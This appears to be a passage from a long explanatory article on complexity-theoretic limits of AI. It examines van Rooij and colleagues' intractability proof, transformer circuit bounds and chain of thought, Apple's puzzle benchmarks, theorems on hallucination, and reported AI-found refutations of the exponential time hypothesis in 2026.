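The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a size k and a source of random pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

1. Some fast program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
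2. No program of at most k bits, fast or slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to determine which case holds. Although the cases are extremely different, van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that telling them apart is intractable.

Now suppose that someone has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, as follows:

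1. Run the method on the random pairs, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, with K equal to k.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs and count its correct predictions.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best score.
4. If that score is clearly above 50%, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

In case 1 there is a perfect program, so each run of the method has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats guessing. In case 2 there is no such program to find, so every program the method returns will score about 50%.

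Suppose n is 100, c is 1/2 and both margins are 1/100. A successful run in case 1 gives a program that is right at least 51% of the time, while no program in case 2 exceeds 50.1%. The chance that 1,000 runs all fail in case 1 is about 1 in 23,000, and a million fresh pairs are enough to tell 51% from 50.1%. The number of runs and tests needed grows polynomially with n, so the procedure is efficient if the learning method is.

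Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so an efficient learning method would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Because the procedure makes random choices, the proof must assume that some problems in NP have no efficient algorithm, even one allowed to use randomness and occasionally make mistakes. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is at least as strong as P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe it, but nobody has proved it.

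The announced refutation of the exponential time hypothesis does not refute this assumption, which only rules out polynomial-time algorithms. For the same reason, the theorem does not support van Rooij and colleagues' claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity will "necessarily consume an *astronomical* amount of resources". NP-hardness alone does not establish that the resources needed would be that large.

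The proof also depends on a limit on program size. In the reduction, the learner must return a program no longer than the shortest perfect one might be. Allowing a program twice that long makes the problem easier. To cover this easier problem, the proof would need a version of case 2 that also rules out the longer programs.

### Two distributions with the same name

The main flaw is in the first step of the reduction. Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D stands for two things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe the engineer's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and the only restriction is that a fast program could generate samples from it. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on such data, and then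 the reduction gives no answer.

The proof works if AI-by-Learning requires a method to succeed on every efficiently sampled distribution, which is how the paper's appendix defines it. But the theorem is then a general result about learning, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy traces this result to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. He compares the mistake to calling one formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. The formula might have only two terms in each clause, and fast algorithms can solve all such formulas.

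The proof uses no facts about people, so Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The same argument would show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network did it well in 2012. The argument would apply equally to the trivial task of learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

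The low standard for success also makes the formal problem easy to solve when D is human behaviour. If behaviours are written out as text, almost every random string is gibberish, so a random guess is very unlikely to look human. A program that always answers "I don't know" does much better, because people could plausibly say that in many situations. This program solves the formal problem without any training, yet it is nothing like a human-level AI.

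Van Rooij and colleagues describe their theorem as a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave the engineer favourable conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they made the engineer's task easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another. The engineer in the theorem gets perfect data, but her method has to work on every distribution that a fast program can sample, whereas a real engineer's method only has to work on the data people produce.

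### Attempts to close the gap

One possible repair is to argue that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and her colleagues consider it important that their theorem covers only distributions that can be sampled efficiently, not all conceivable ones. He answers that this restriction excludes very little, since it still allows a population whose members mostly utter ungrammatical strings.

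Another repair relies on people's ability to follow instructions. Someone with pen and paper can carry out many algorithms, including some whose results no efficient method can learn to predict, so human behaviour might contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and notes that the complicated ones they do use probably exist as Python code, which could be in the training data. If the data include people's written working, learning may become easier. If someone deliberately leaves the working out, the problem may be hard but no longer interesting. For example, no method can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret one-time pad, but no other person can predict them either, so an AI that fails at this does not fall short of human ability.

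A third obstacle is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns to others that fit the data equally well. Convolutional neural networks, for example, check every part of a picture for the same small features, which suits photographs. A proof about human behaviour would have to address the possibility that some bias suits that behaviour just as well. Neerlandistiek (2024), in a notice of a talk by van Rooij, states the theorem with the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This condition matters because a good inductive bias amounts to such an assumption.

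Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI through learning to be inevitable. He says only that they have not proved it infeasible. His reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

Van Rooij and Guest still rely on their theorem. Their review *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which cites work from 2025, says that the sun will die out before machine learning produces human-level AI. It does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In a footnote, they concede that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", but not across all domains. The 2024 paper had already argued that engineers could not build a human-level system by combining systems for such tasks, because an efficient way of making and combining them would also solve the whole problem efficiently.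 That argument assumes the theorem, so it has the same gap.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an objection from the history of life. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or humans are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Of the two, Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP. A simpler response is to doubt that the task is intractable. Even if the objection succeeds, it does not refute van Rooij and colleagues' narrower claim about learning from examples, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour. Evolution also had billions of years and a planet full of organisms to work with.

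### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, an older result that David Wolpert published in 1996, also sounds like a general limit on learning. Under the theorem, all learning methods have the same accuracy on unseen inputs when averaged equally over every possible rule.

A small case shows why. Three on-off switches have eight settings, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each setting, so there are 256 rules. Suppose a learner has seen the correct values for six settings. Four rules still fit, because the two unseen values could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both values right under one rule, one value right under two rules, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, it gets half the unseen values right, the same as tossing a coin. The result is the same for every learning method and every set of six examples.

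This theorem requires no unproven assumption, and faster computers would not help, because the examples contain no information about the unseen settings. But it gives equal weight to every possible rule, and almost every rule is a huge table of values with no pattern. With 100 switches, there are 2^(2^100) rules but fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, so almost none of the rules can be computed by a program that short. The theorem would limit AI in practice only if the world were like a rule chosen at random. As Guerzhoy notes, a good model exists for any particular computable function.

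Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem avoids this weakness, because case 1 guarantees a pattern that a small program captures. A moderate number of examples would usually be enough to identify such a program if the learner had time to check every candidate. The obstacle is computing time, as in cryptography.

### Learning a cipher

A cipher is a short rule that anyone with its secret key can compute quickly. Let x be a block of text and y the first bit of its encryption. Suppose a learning method could study many pairs (x, y) and then predict y correctly for 51% of new blocks. An attacker could use it to tell the cipher from a source of random bits, since no method can predict random bits more than 50% of the time. Cryptographers design ciphers so that no feasible test can tell the two apart. If they have succeeded, no feasible learning method can predict y this well.

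In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct families of functions with this property from simpler cryptographic tools. The resulting limit is in one way stronger than one based on NP-hardness, because it holds for typical keys and not only for the worst ones. But it assumes that secure ciphers exist, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

Whether this limits the learning of human behaviour depends on whether that behaviour resembles a cipher. There is some reason to think much of it doesn't, since a language survives only if children can learn it largely from examples. Children start with brains that evolution has shaped, so their success doesn't prove that a machine can do the same, but it does show that at least one inductive bias works for learning language.

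### Parity with noise

Ciphers are complicated, but some simple rules also seem infeasible to learn. In the parity problem, someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of n bits. The label of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in the secret positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels.

Without errors, this is easy. Suppose there are four positions, and the first and third are secret. The string 1100 has the label 1, and 0100 has the label 0. When two strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, the label of the result is the sum of their labels. Here the result is 1000 with the label 1, so the first position must be secret. A program that combines examples systematically can find the whole set from slightly more than n examples in about n³ steps.

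Now suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. The sum of two examples has a wrong label if exactly one of the originals was wrong, which happens 18% of the time. A sum of ten examples has the right label about 55% of the time, and a sum of fifty only 50.0007% of the time. With 1,000 positions, the systematic method adds together hundreds of examples, so its results are almost random.

Another method is to pick n examples and solve the problem as if their labels were all correct. With 100 positions, the chance of picking only correct labels is about 1 in 38,000, so a computer will soon succeed. With 1,000 positions, the chance is about 1 in 6 × 10^45.

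The data are enough to identify the secret set. Given 10,000 examples with 1,000 positions each, the secret set agrees with about 90% of the labels, and the chance that any other set agrees with even 70% is less than 1 in 10^46. But there are 2^1000 sets to check, and a set that differs from the secret one in a single position agrees with only about half of the labels, just like a completely wrong set. This is a serious obstacle for neural networks, because they learn by making small changes that improve their predictions.

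In 2000 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found an algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This is faster than checking every set, but much slower than polynomial time. Cryptographers have designed encryption schemes on the assumption that no efficient algorithm exists. That assumption is a conjecture, and it isn't known to follow from P ≠ NP.

A small change to the data makes the problem easy. Suppose each example also records, after each position, whether the count of 1s in the secret positions so far is odd or even. Each entry has a 10% chance of being wrong. Wherever the string has a 1, the entry should differ from the previous one if the position is secret and match it if it isn't. Comparing the two entries classifies the position correctly 82% of the time, so a majority vote over 200 examples would almost certainly classify all 1,000 positions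 correctly. This is why it matters in Guerzhoy's objection whether the training data include people's working or only their final answers.

### What a valid proof would have to specify

An impossibility proof cannot be about one fixed distribution of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program reproduces that behaviour, so a "learning method" that ignored its data and printed this program would solve the problem immediately. Nobody knows which program to print, but because it exists, the claim that no efficient method exists is false.

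The proof would therefore have to define a family of possible human populations and require one learning method to work for all of them. The definition would have to be precise and use facts about people that engineers know or could build into the method. If the family is too broad, it includes populations that behave like ciphers, and the theorem is true but has little to do with humans. Each fact about real people narrows the family and makes hardness more difficult to prove.

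A proof would also have to define which behaviours count as human-like in each situation. The standard must be high enough to fail a program that always says "I don't know", but a person must be able to meet it without access to other people's secrets. The proof would also have to specify whether the learner receives only situations and responses, or also written working, textbooks, computer code and the chance to ask questions. Because people deal with situations of limited length, it would need to show that the computation required is already infeasible at those lengths, not just that it eventually grows faster than any polynomial.

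Finally, the proof would need a reduction that outputs only data a population in the family could have produced. For parity with noise, the reduction would have to turn each secret set into a believable population, so that any method able to learn that population's behaviour would also find the secret set. A complete mathematical description of human behaviour would be close to the program that Dr. Ingenia is looking for, so the proof would have to rely on a few properties of that behaviour that are exact enough to reason about and strong enough to make learning hard. Nobody has yet identified such properties.

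## What are language models provably unable to compute?

Language models share the limits of all programs. Only a few further limits are proven, and the best known apply to a model that has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. If a standard conjecture is true, such a model cannot track the order of five cards through arbitrarily long series of shuffles, whatever its training. A model that writes out intermediate steps does not have this limit, and with enough steps it can solve any problem in P. These theorems describe what a network could compute with the right weights (the strengths of its connections). They do not show whether training would find those weights.

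### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has two stages:

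1. Attention combines information from different tokens. For each token, the layer scores how relevant the tokens up to that point are, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to average vectors computed from those tokens.
2. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately.

In the usual conversion, a token with score s gets a share proportional to e^s. If three tokens score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% and the other two split the remaining 21%.

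After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to choose the next token, adds that token to the text and starts another pass. Within a pass, a layer can process all the tokens at the same time, but the layers must run one after another. A longer text increases the work in each layer but not the number of layers, so the number of consecutive stages in a pass is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand.

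### Why a single pass stays within TC0

One pass through a transformer resembles a circuit of constant depth. TC0 is the class of functions that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute if their gates can output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one pass computes only functions in TC0 if the transformer stores each number in at most a fixed multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log n is about 20.

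The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a polynomial-size circuit can contain a table of all its values. Attention also adds up n numbers, which vote-counting circuits can do in constant depth. If the addition takes depth a, a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d. With 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200a for text of any length.

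*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that what a transformer can compute in one pass depends on its numerical precision. If the number of bits used to store each value stays fixed while the text grows, one pass computes only functions in AC0, the class of functions computed by constant-depth circuits without vote-counting gates. Such circuits provably cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long row are 1s. A transformer can do this easily if its precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length.

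TC0 is also larger than its definition might suggest, since it includes sorting a list and multiplying or dividing n-digit numbers. Simulating a pass takes memory proportional only to log n, and a hierarchy theorem for memory shows that some problems in PSPACE need more. This gives an unconditional limit on what one pass can compute. For example, no fixed transformer with logarithmic precision can work out in one pass who wins from every position in the board game Hex, on boards of every size.

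Far less is known if the weights can change with the length of the input. Fortnow's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) treats neural networks this way because developers train new weights whenever they build a larger model. Nobody has proved that NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains a problem that TC0 circuits can't solve when a different circuit is allowed for each input length. Fortnow would find it incredibly surprising if such circuits could solve even every problem in P.

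Proofs that a particular task lies outside TC0 are rare even for fixed transformers. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) considers the task of working out what a student knows when each concept depends on others in a deep tree of prerequisites. No one has proved whether TC0 circuits can do this in general.

### Tracking shuffled cards

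Five cards start in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first two gives BACDE, moving the first card to the end gives ACDEB, and swapping the first two again gives CADEB. Five cards have only 120 possible orders, so a person can follow any number of shuffles by remembering the current order. The model's task is to read a list of n shuffles and immediately output card A's final position.

Combining the shuffles in pairs is faster than following them one by one. Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle, so each round of combining neighbouring pairs halves the list, and a list of 1,024 shuffles takes ten rounds. This puts the task in NC1, which contains TC0. NC1 is the class of functions that polynomial-size circuits can compute if each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n.

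In 1986 David Barrington proved that this task is as hard as anything in NC1. His proof turns the gates of a circuit into shuffles. Take two input bits, x and y, and two shuffles, S and T, and follow four instructions:

1. If x is 1, do S.
2. If y is 1, do T.
3. If x is 1, undo S.
4. If y is 1, undo T.

If x is 0, only T and its reversal can be applied, so the cards end up where they started. The same happens if y is 0. If both are 1, a suitable choice of S and T leaves the cards in a different order, so the final order shows whether x and y are both 1, which is the output of an AND gate. With five cards, the combined shuffle can serve as S or T in another gate, so a whole circuit becomes one long list of shuffles. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n gives at most n² shuffles. With four cards or fewer, repeating this construction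 eventually produces shuffles that do nothing, and TC0 circuits can track shuffles of so few cards.

If a single pass could track five cards through lists of every length, TC0 would therefore equal NC1. Most complexity theorists expect TC0 to be smaller, but no one has proved it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even TC0 = P remains possible. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes several lower bounds that AI companies announced in late November 2026, but none concerns TC0 and NC1.

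The words "every length" also matter in practice, because the theorem only implies that a given model would fail on some long enough list. Combining a million shuffles in pairs takes 20 rounds, so if each round needed five layers, a model with 100 layers could track a million shuffles in one pass.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A model can avoid the problem by writing down the order of the cards after each shuffle. Each pass then only has to combine the latest order with the next shuffle, which it can do with a small table. This is an example of chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate text and reads it back before answering.

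*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the benefit of chain of thought depends on how much the model writes.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only functions in TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a program can do with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking the cards, but nothing that takes much longer than n² steps |
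| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof for P shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the model writes a token that records what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. The model does not store the tape, so it has to work out which symbol is under the head:

1. It adds up all the moves so far to find the head's current position.
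2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position.
3. It looks up the symbol that the machine wrote there.

For example, after moving right, right and left, the head is one cell to the right of where it started. It was last there after the first move, so the model looks up what the machine wrote there before its second move.

Attention produces averages instead of sums, so a tape head in position 3 shows up as 3/10 after ten steps but as 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore pair each average with one divided by the number of steps, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These pairs point in the same direction, so rescaling them to the same length makes them identical, and attention can then match them. Transformers already include a similar rescaling operation.

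The theorem makes idealised assumptions, including a slightly modified rescaling operation, attention split equally among only the top-scoring tokens, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Real models can read only a limited amount of text, such as 256,000 tokens. As Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge, a polynomial number of passes through a large model may also take too much computation to be practical.

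Zhiyuan Li and colleagues prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit of T gates, for example by working out one gate per step.

### Loops, blank tokens and tools

Developers can also give a model more consecutive stages without making it write anything, by using a looped transformer, which sends its vectors through the same layers several times. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites results showing that a given number of loops can compute at least as much as the same number of written steps, and strictly more when that number is logarithmic. In the card example, about 20 rounds of pairing are enough for a million shuffles, whereas a model that writes the order after each shuffle needs a million steps.

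Another method adds blank tokens to the input. Each one gives the model an extra place to calculate but does not increase the number of stages. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer with logarithmic precision and enough blank tokens can compute every function in TC0, in effect by assigning tokens to the gates of a circuit that computes the function. Blank tokens alone do not let it compute functions outside TC0.

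Changing a model's layers can also reduce the amount of written working it needs. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves this for some tasks, using models that combine attention with layers that update a running memory as they read. The comparison is not exact, because the limit applies to standard attention and the hybrid uses a modified form.

Tools make the single-pass limit matter even less. A model that can run Python can write a short loop that tracks a million shuffles. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model with unchanged weights could simulate a universal Turing machine if it could read and write an external memory. None of these additions lets a model solve undecidable problems, because the combined system is still a program.

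### What training finds

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their result does not show that training will find a transformer that can do these computations. Training can fail to find weights that work even for a simple task. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak chose weights by hand that let a transformer determine whether a string of any length has an odd number of 1s, but transformers that learn this task from short strings often fail on longer ones.

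In Li and colleagues' experiments, small transformers did not learn to combine shuffles of five objects well unless they could write out the partial results. Including partial results in the training data also makes learning easier, as it did for parity with noise, but a model may still learn a shortcut that works only for inputs of the lengths it saw in training.

### The cost of one pass

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether another model has done so. They start from the number of operations attention requires, about N²·d for N tokens represented by vectors of length d, and conclude that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more. Their theorem states that if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, the model will "unavoidably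 hallucinate", meaning it will give a false answer or reach a correct one only by accident.

They give three examples. Listing every string of k tokens takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with k. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the standard method takes about n³ steps. In the third, an AI agent must check whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which by brute force means comparing it with about 10^17 others.

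The main error is to compare the computation needed for a whole task with the computation needed to produce one token. Each new token requires another pass through the model, so a response of a million tokens takes a million passes. When a model lists all strings of a given length, its total computation grows with the list. Sikka and Sikka reply that reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, still use the same basic operation. But a computer also uses the same basic operations for every program, and it solves harder problems by repeating them.

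The matrix example fails even for a single pass. A prompt that contains two 100-by-100 matrices has at least 20,000 tokens, so N² is at least 400 million, while the standard method needs only a million multiplications. Matrix multiplication is also in TC0, because a circuit can calculate all the products at once and then add them. One can also prove that a route is the shortest without comparing it with every other route, as in the case of the Swedish tour.

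A pass can also take more than N²·d operations. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations when the model Llama-3.2-3B processed 17 tokens. Its vectors have 3,072 entries, so N²·d is less than a million. The formula leaves out the multiplication of vectors by the model's fixed weights, which makes up most of the work on short texts.

Their other, stronger reply about reasoning models is that developers limit how much a model may write, and many tasks need more steps than the limit allows. But this is true of any computer restricted to a fixed number of steps, and a model that reaches its limit can output a message that it ran out of steps instead of a made-up answer. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together, or models combined with other software, can do more.

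### Apple's puzzles

Sikka and Sikka cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, as evidence that reasoning models break down. The Apple researchers tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
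| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space | n² + 2n |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless the actor's own agent is present | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of n blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty, and on the hardest versions every model's accuracy fell to zero. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. With ten discs, accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi was at or close to zero. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less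 working even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

The theorems about transformers don't predict these failures. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and choosing each move is easy once the model has written down the current position. A simpler explanation is that small errors compound. At 99% accuracy per move, the chance of a perfect run is 73% for 31 moves but about 0.003% for 1,023. This would explain a sudden drop in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi. It doesn't explain the failure on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, which the Apple researchers thought might be rare in the training data.

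Alex Lawsen soon published a reply with two main objections. The first was that Apple had asked for complete lists of moves, and long lists exceeded the limit on the models' output. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 15 discs needs some 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models could write one. The second objection was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple had counted these cases as failures.

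Both objections are correct for the largest puzzles. But the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs needs only about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit, and the river-crossing puzzle can be solved with three pairs. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also weak evidence of reasoning, since many textbooks include one.

Later tests gave mixed results. In July 2025, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that a newer reasoning model solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once they excluded the impossible cases, but it still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight discs. In November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It used a small language model that was already available when Apple ran its tests. In each call, the model chose one move using a strategy it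 was given, and the system accepted a move once it led every alternative by enough votes.

Voting can remove almost all errors if they are independent, but it does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a system repeatedly asks a model to choose between two moves, and accepts a move once it is four votes ahead. If each call is right 99% of the time, the chance of accepting the wrong move is about 1 in 99^4, or 1 in 96 million, so the system would make a million moves without error about 99% of the time.

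### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Two well-known papers claim to show that language models must sometimes hallucinate, but they rely on very different assumptions. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer and that any other response is a hallucination. They use a diagonal argument like Turing's. Given a list of models, they define the correct answer to question 1 to differ from model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from the outputs of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong about infinitely many questions.

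This proof chooses the correct answers so that the models fail. The answers to real questions about history or medicine don't depend on what models output, so the theorem does not show how often models get such questions wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns that results from diagonal arguments need careful interpretation in practice. A model can fail on infinitely many prompts that users are very unlikely to send. For instance, it might fail only on prompts longer than any its users send.

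The theorem does not apply to a model that may say "I don't know" if that response does not count as an error. A model that always said "I don't know" would never make a false claim. But there is still a limit on how often a reliable model can give an answer. Suppose a program was never wrong about whether other programs stop, and answered "I don't know" in only finitely many cases. A programmer could solve the halting problem by adding the correct answers for those cases to the program. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, any program that is always truthful about halting must say "I don't know" in infinitely many cases.

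*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a setting in which a program can't abstain. An opponent secretly chooses a language, defined as a set of valid strings, and reveals examples from it. The program must keep producing new valid strings. Allowing a higher error rate lets programs handle strictly more collections of possible languages, but for some collections the opponent can make any given program fail every time.

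Adam Kalai and colleagues make a more realistic argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They consider a base model, which has been trained only to imitate text, and facts without a pattern, such as the birthdays of little-known people. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share missing from the text, and a model can't work out a missing birthday. The result also assumes that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated, so that it doesn't heavily favour one date without evidence.

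Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that models keep guessing partly because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score.

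"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A model with 60% confidence in its answer would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with 90% confidence would gain 0.6.

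## Which believed speed limits do AI systems claim to have broken?

Since October 2026, AI companies have claimed to break several speed limits that many computer scientists believed in. The most important is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and the others concern 3SUM, shortest paths in networks and the Fourier transform. All of these limits were conjectures, so the claims contradict no theorem. The claims have brought no known practical speed-up. The proofs against ETH guarantee an advantage over older methods only for formulas far too large for any computer to store.

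### Two refutations in one day

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic announced a refutation by its own model a few hours later. Both models found their proofs on 16 October, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Impagliazzo, who had proposed ETH with Paturi, told reporters that the coincidence was a complete shock.

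Both algorithms do more than a refutation requires, because they count exactly how many assignments make a formula true instead of only deciding whether there is one. They also work for clauses of any fixed length. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both algorithms on a formula with n variables:

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

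Here C is a constant that depends on the clause length. According to ETH, the exponent is always at least some fixed fraction of n. In the new bound, that fraction is C · log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero extremely slowly as n grows. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the factor log log n disappears.

### What Lean and the reviewers have checked

Lean accepted a formal version of OpenAI's proof on 17 October, the day after the model found the proof, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the formal version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper's formula above. That bound is still low enough to refute ETH, so the Lean check supports OpenAI's refutation. Anthropic says that Lean has verified its proof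 too.

A Lean check catches gaps in an argument, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Here much depends on how the statement defines running time. If it counted a huge calculation as one step, a slow algorithm would look fast. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) mentions a Turing machine in Anthropic's Lean proof, which leaves less room for this mistake.

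Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, are leading an independent review. Enter.co reports that they did not want their participation to count as certification, and that they asked OpenAI for all its raw data. The company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference on the result. An advisory panel on mathematics that OpenAI had set up recommended that companies not pick individuals for early access to results. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the panel's reasons, which include biased selection and the risk that a company uses its reviewers' reputations to gain credibility.

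The reviewers had apparently not made a verdict public by the end of November. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams says he had long doubted ETH and felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

Other specialists differ in how firmly they state the result. Brunner and colleagues write that ETH is false. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still calls the algorithms "reported", and Gasarch wrote on 1 November, on the blog he shares with Fortnow, that he would assume the proofs were correct. There is good reason to think they are, because both companies report machine-checked proofs and the methods differ. GeekWeek describes the two proofs as almost identical, but Majdoddin's analysis places OpenAI's algorithm outside the class that contains Anthropic's. A single subtle mistake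 is therefore unlikely to have invalidated both.

### Counting solutions by splitting the formula

Counting a formula's solutions is much easier when the formula splits into parts that share no variables. If 100 variables fall into two groups of 50 and no clause contains variables from both, a program can count the solutions for each group and multiply the results. That takes about 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not split, because their clauses connect all the variables. OpenAI's algorithm gradually changes the formula until it splits, counts the solutions of the changed formula, and works back to the count for the original.

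Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give a small example with two clauses:

(x or y) and (y or z)

Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula: the four with y true, and the one with y false and x and z true. The clauses share y, so the formula does not split into independent parts.

Algebra can count the assignments that satisfy both clauses, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a score of 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. For example, the score of the second clause is y + z − yz. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight assignments and adding up the products gives 5.

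Now replace y with (1 − T)y + Tz in the second clause only, where T is a number we can choose. The total has two parts:

1. When z is 1, the second clause scores 1 whatever T is. The first clause holds for three of the four settings of x and y, so these assignments contribute 3.
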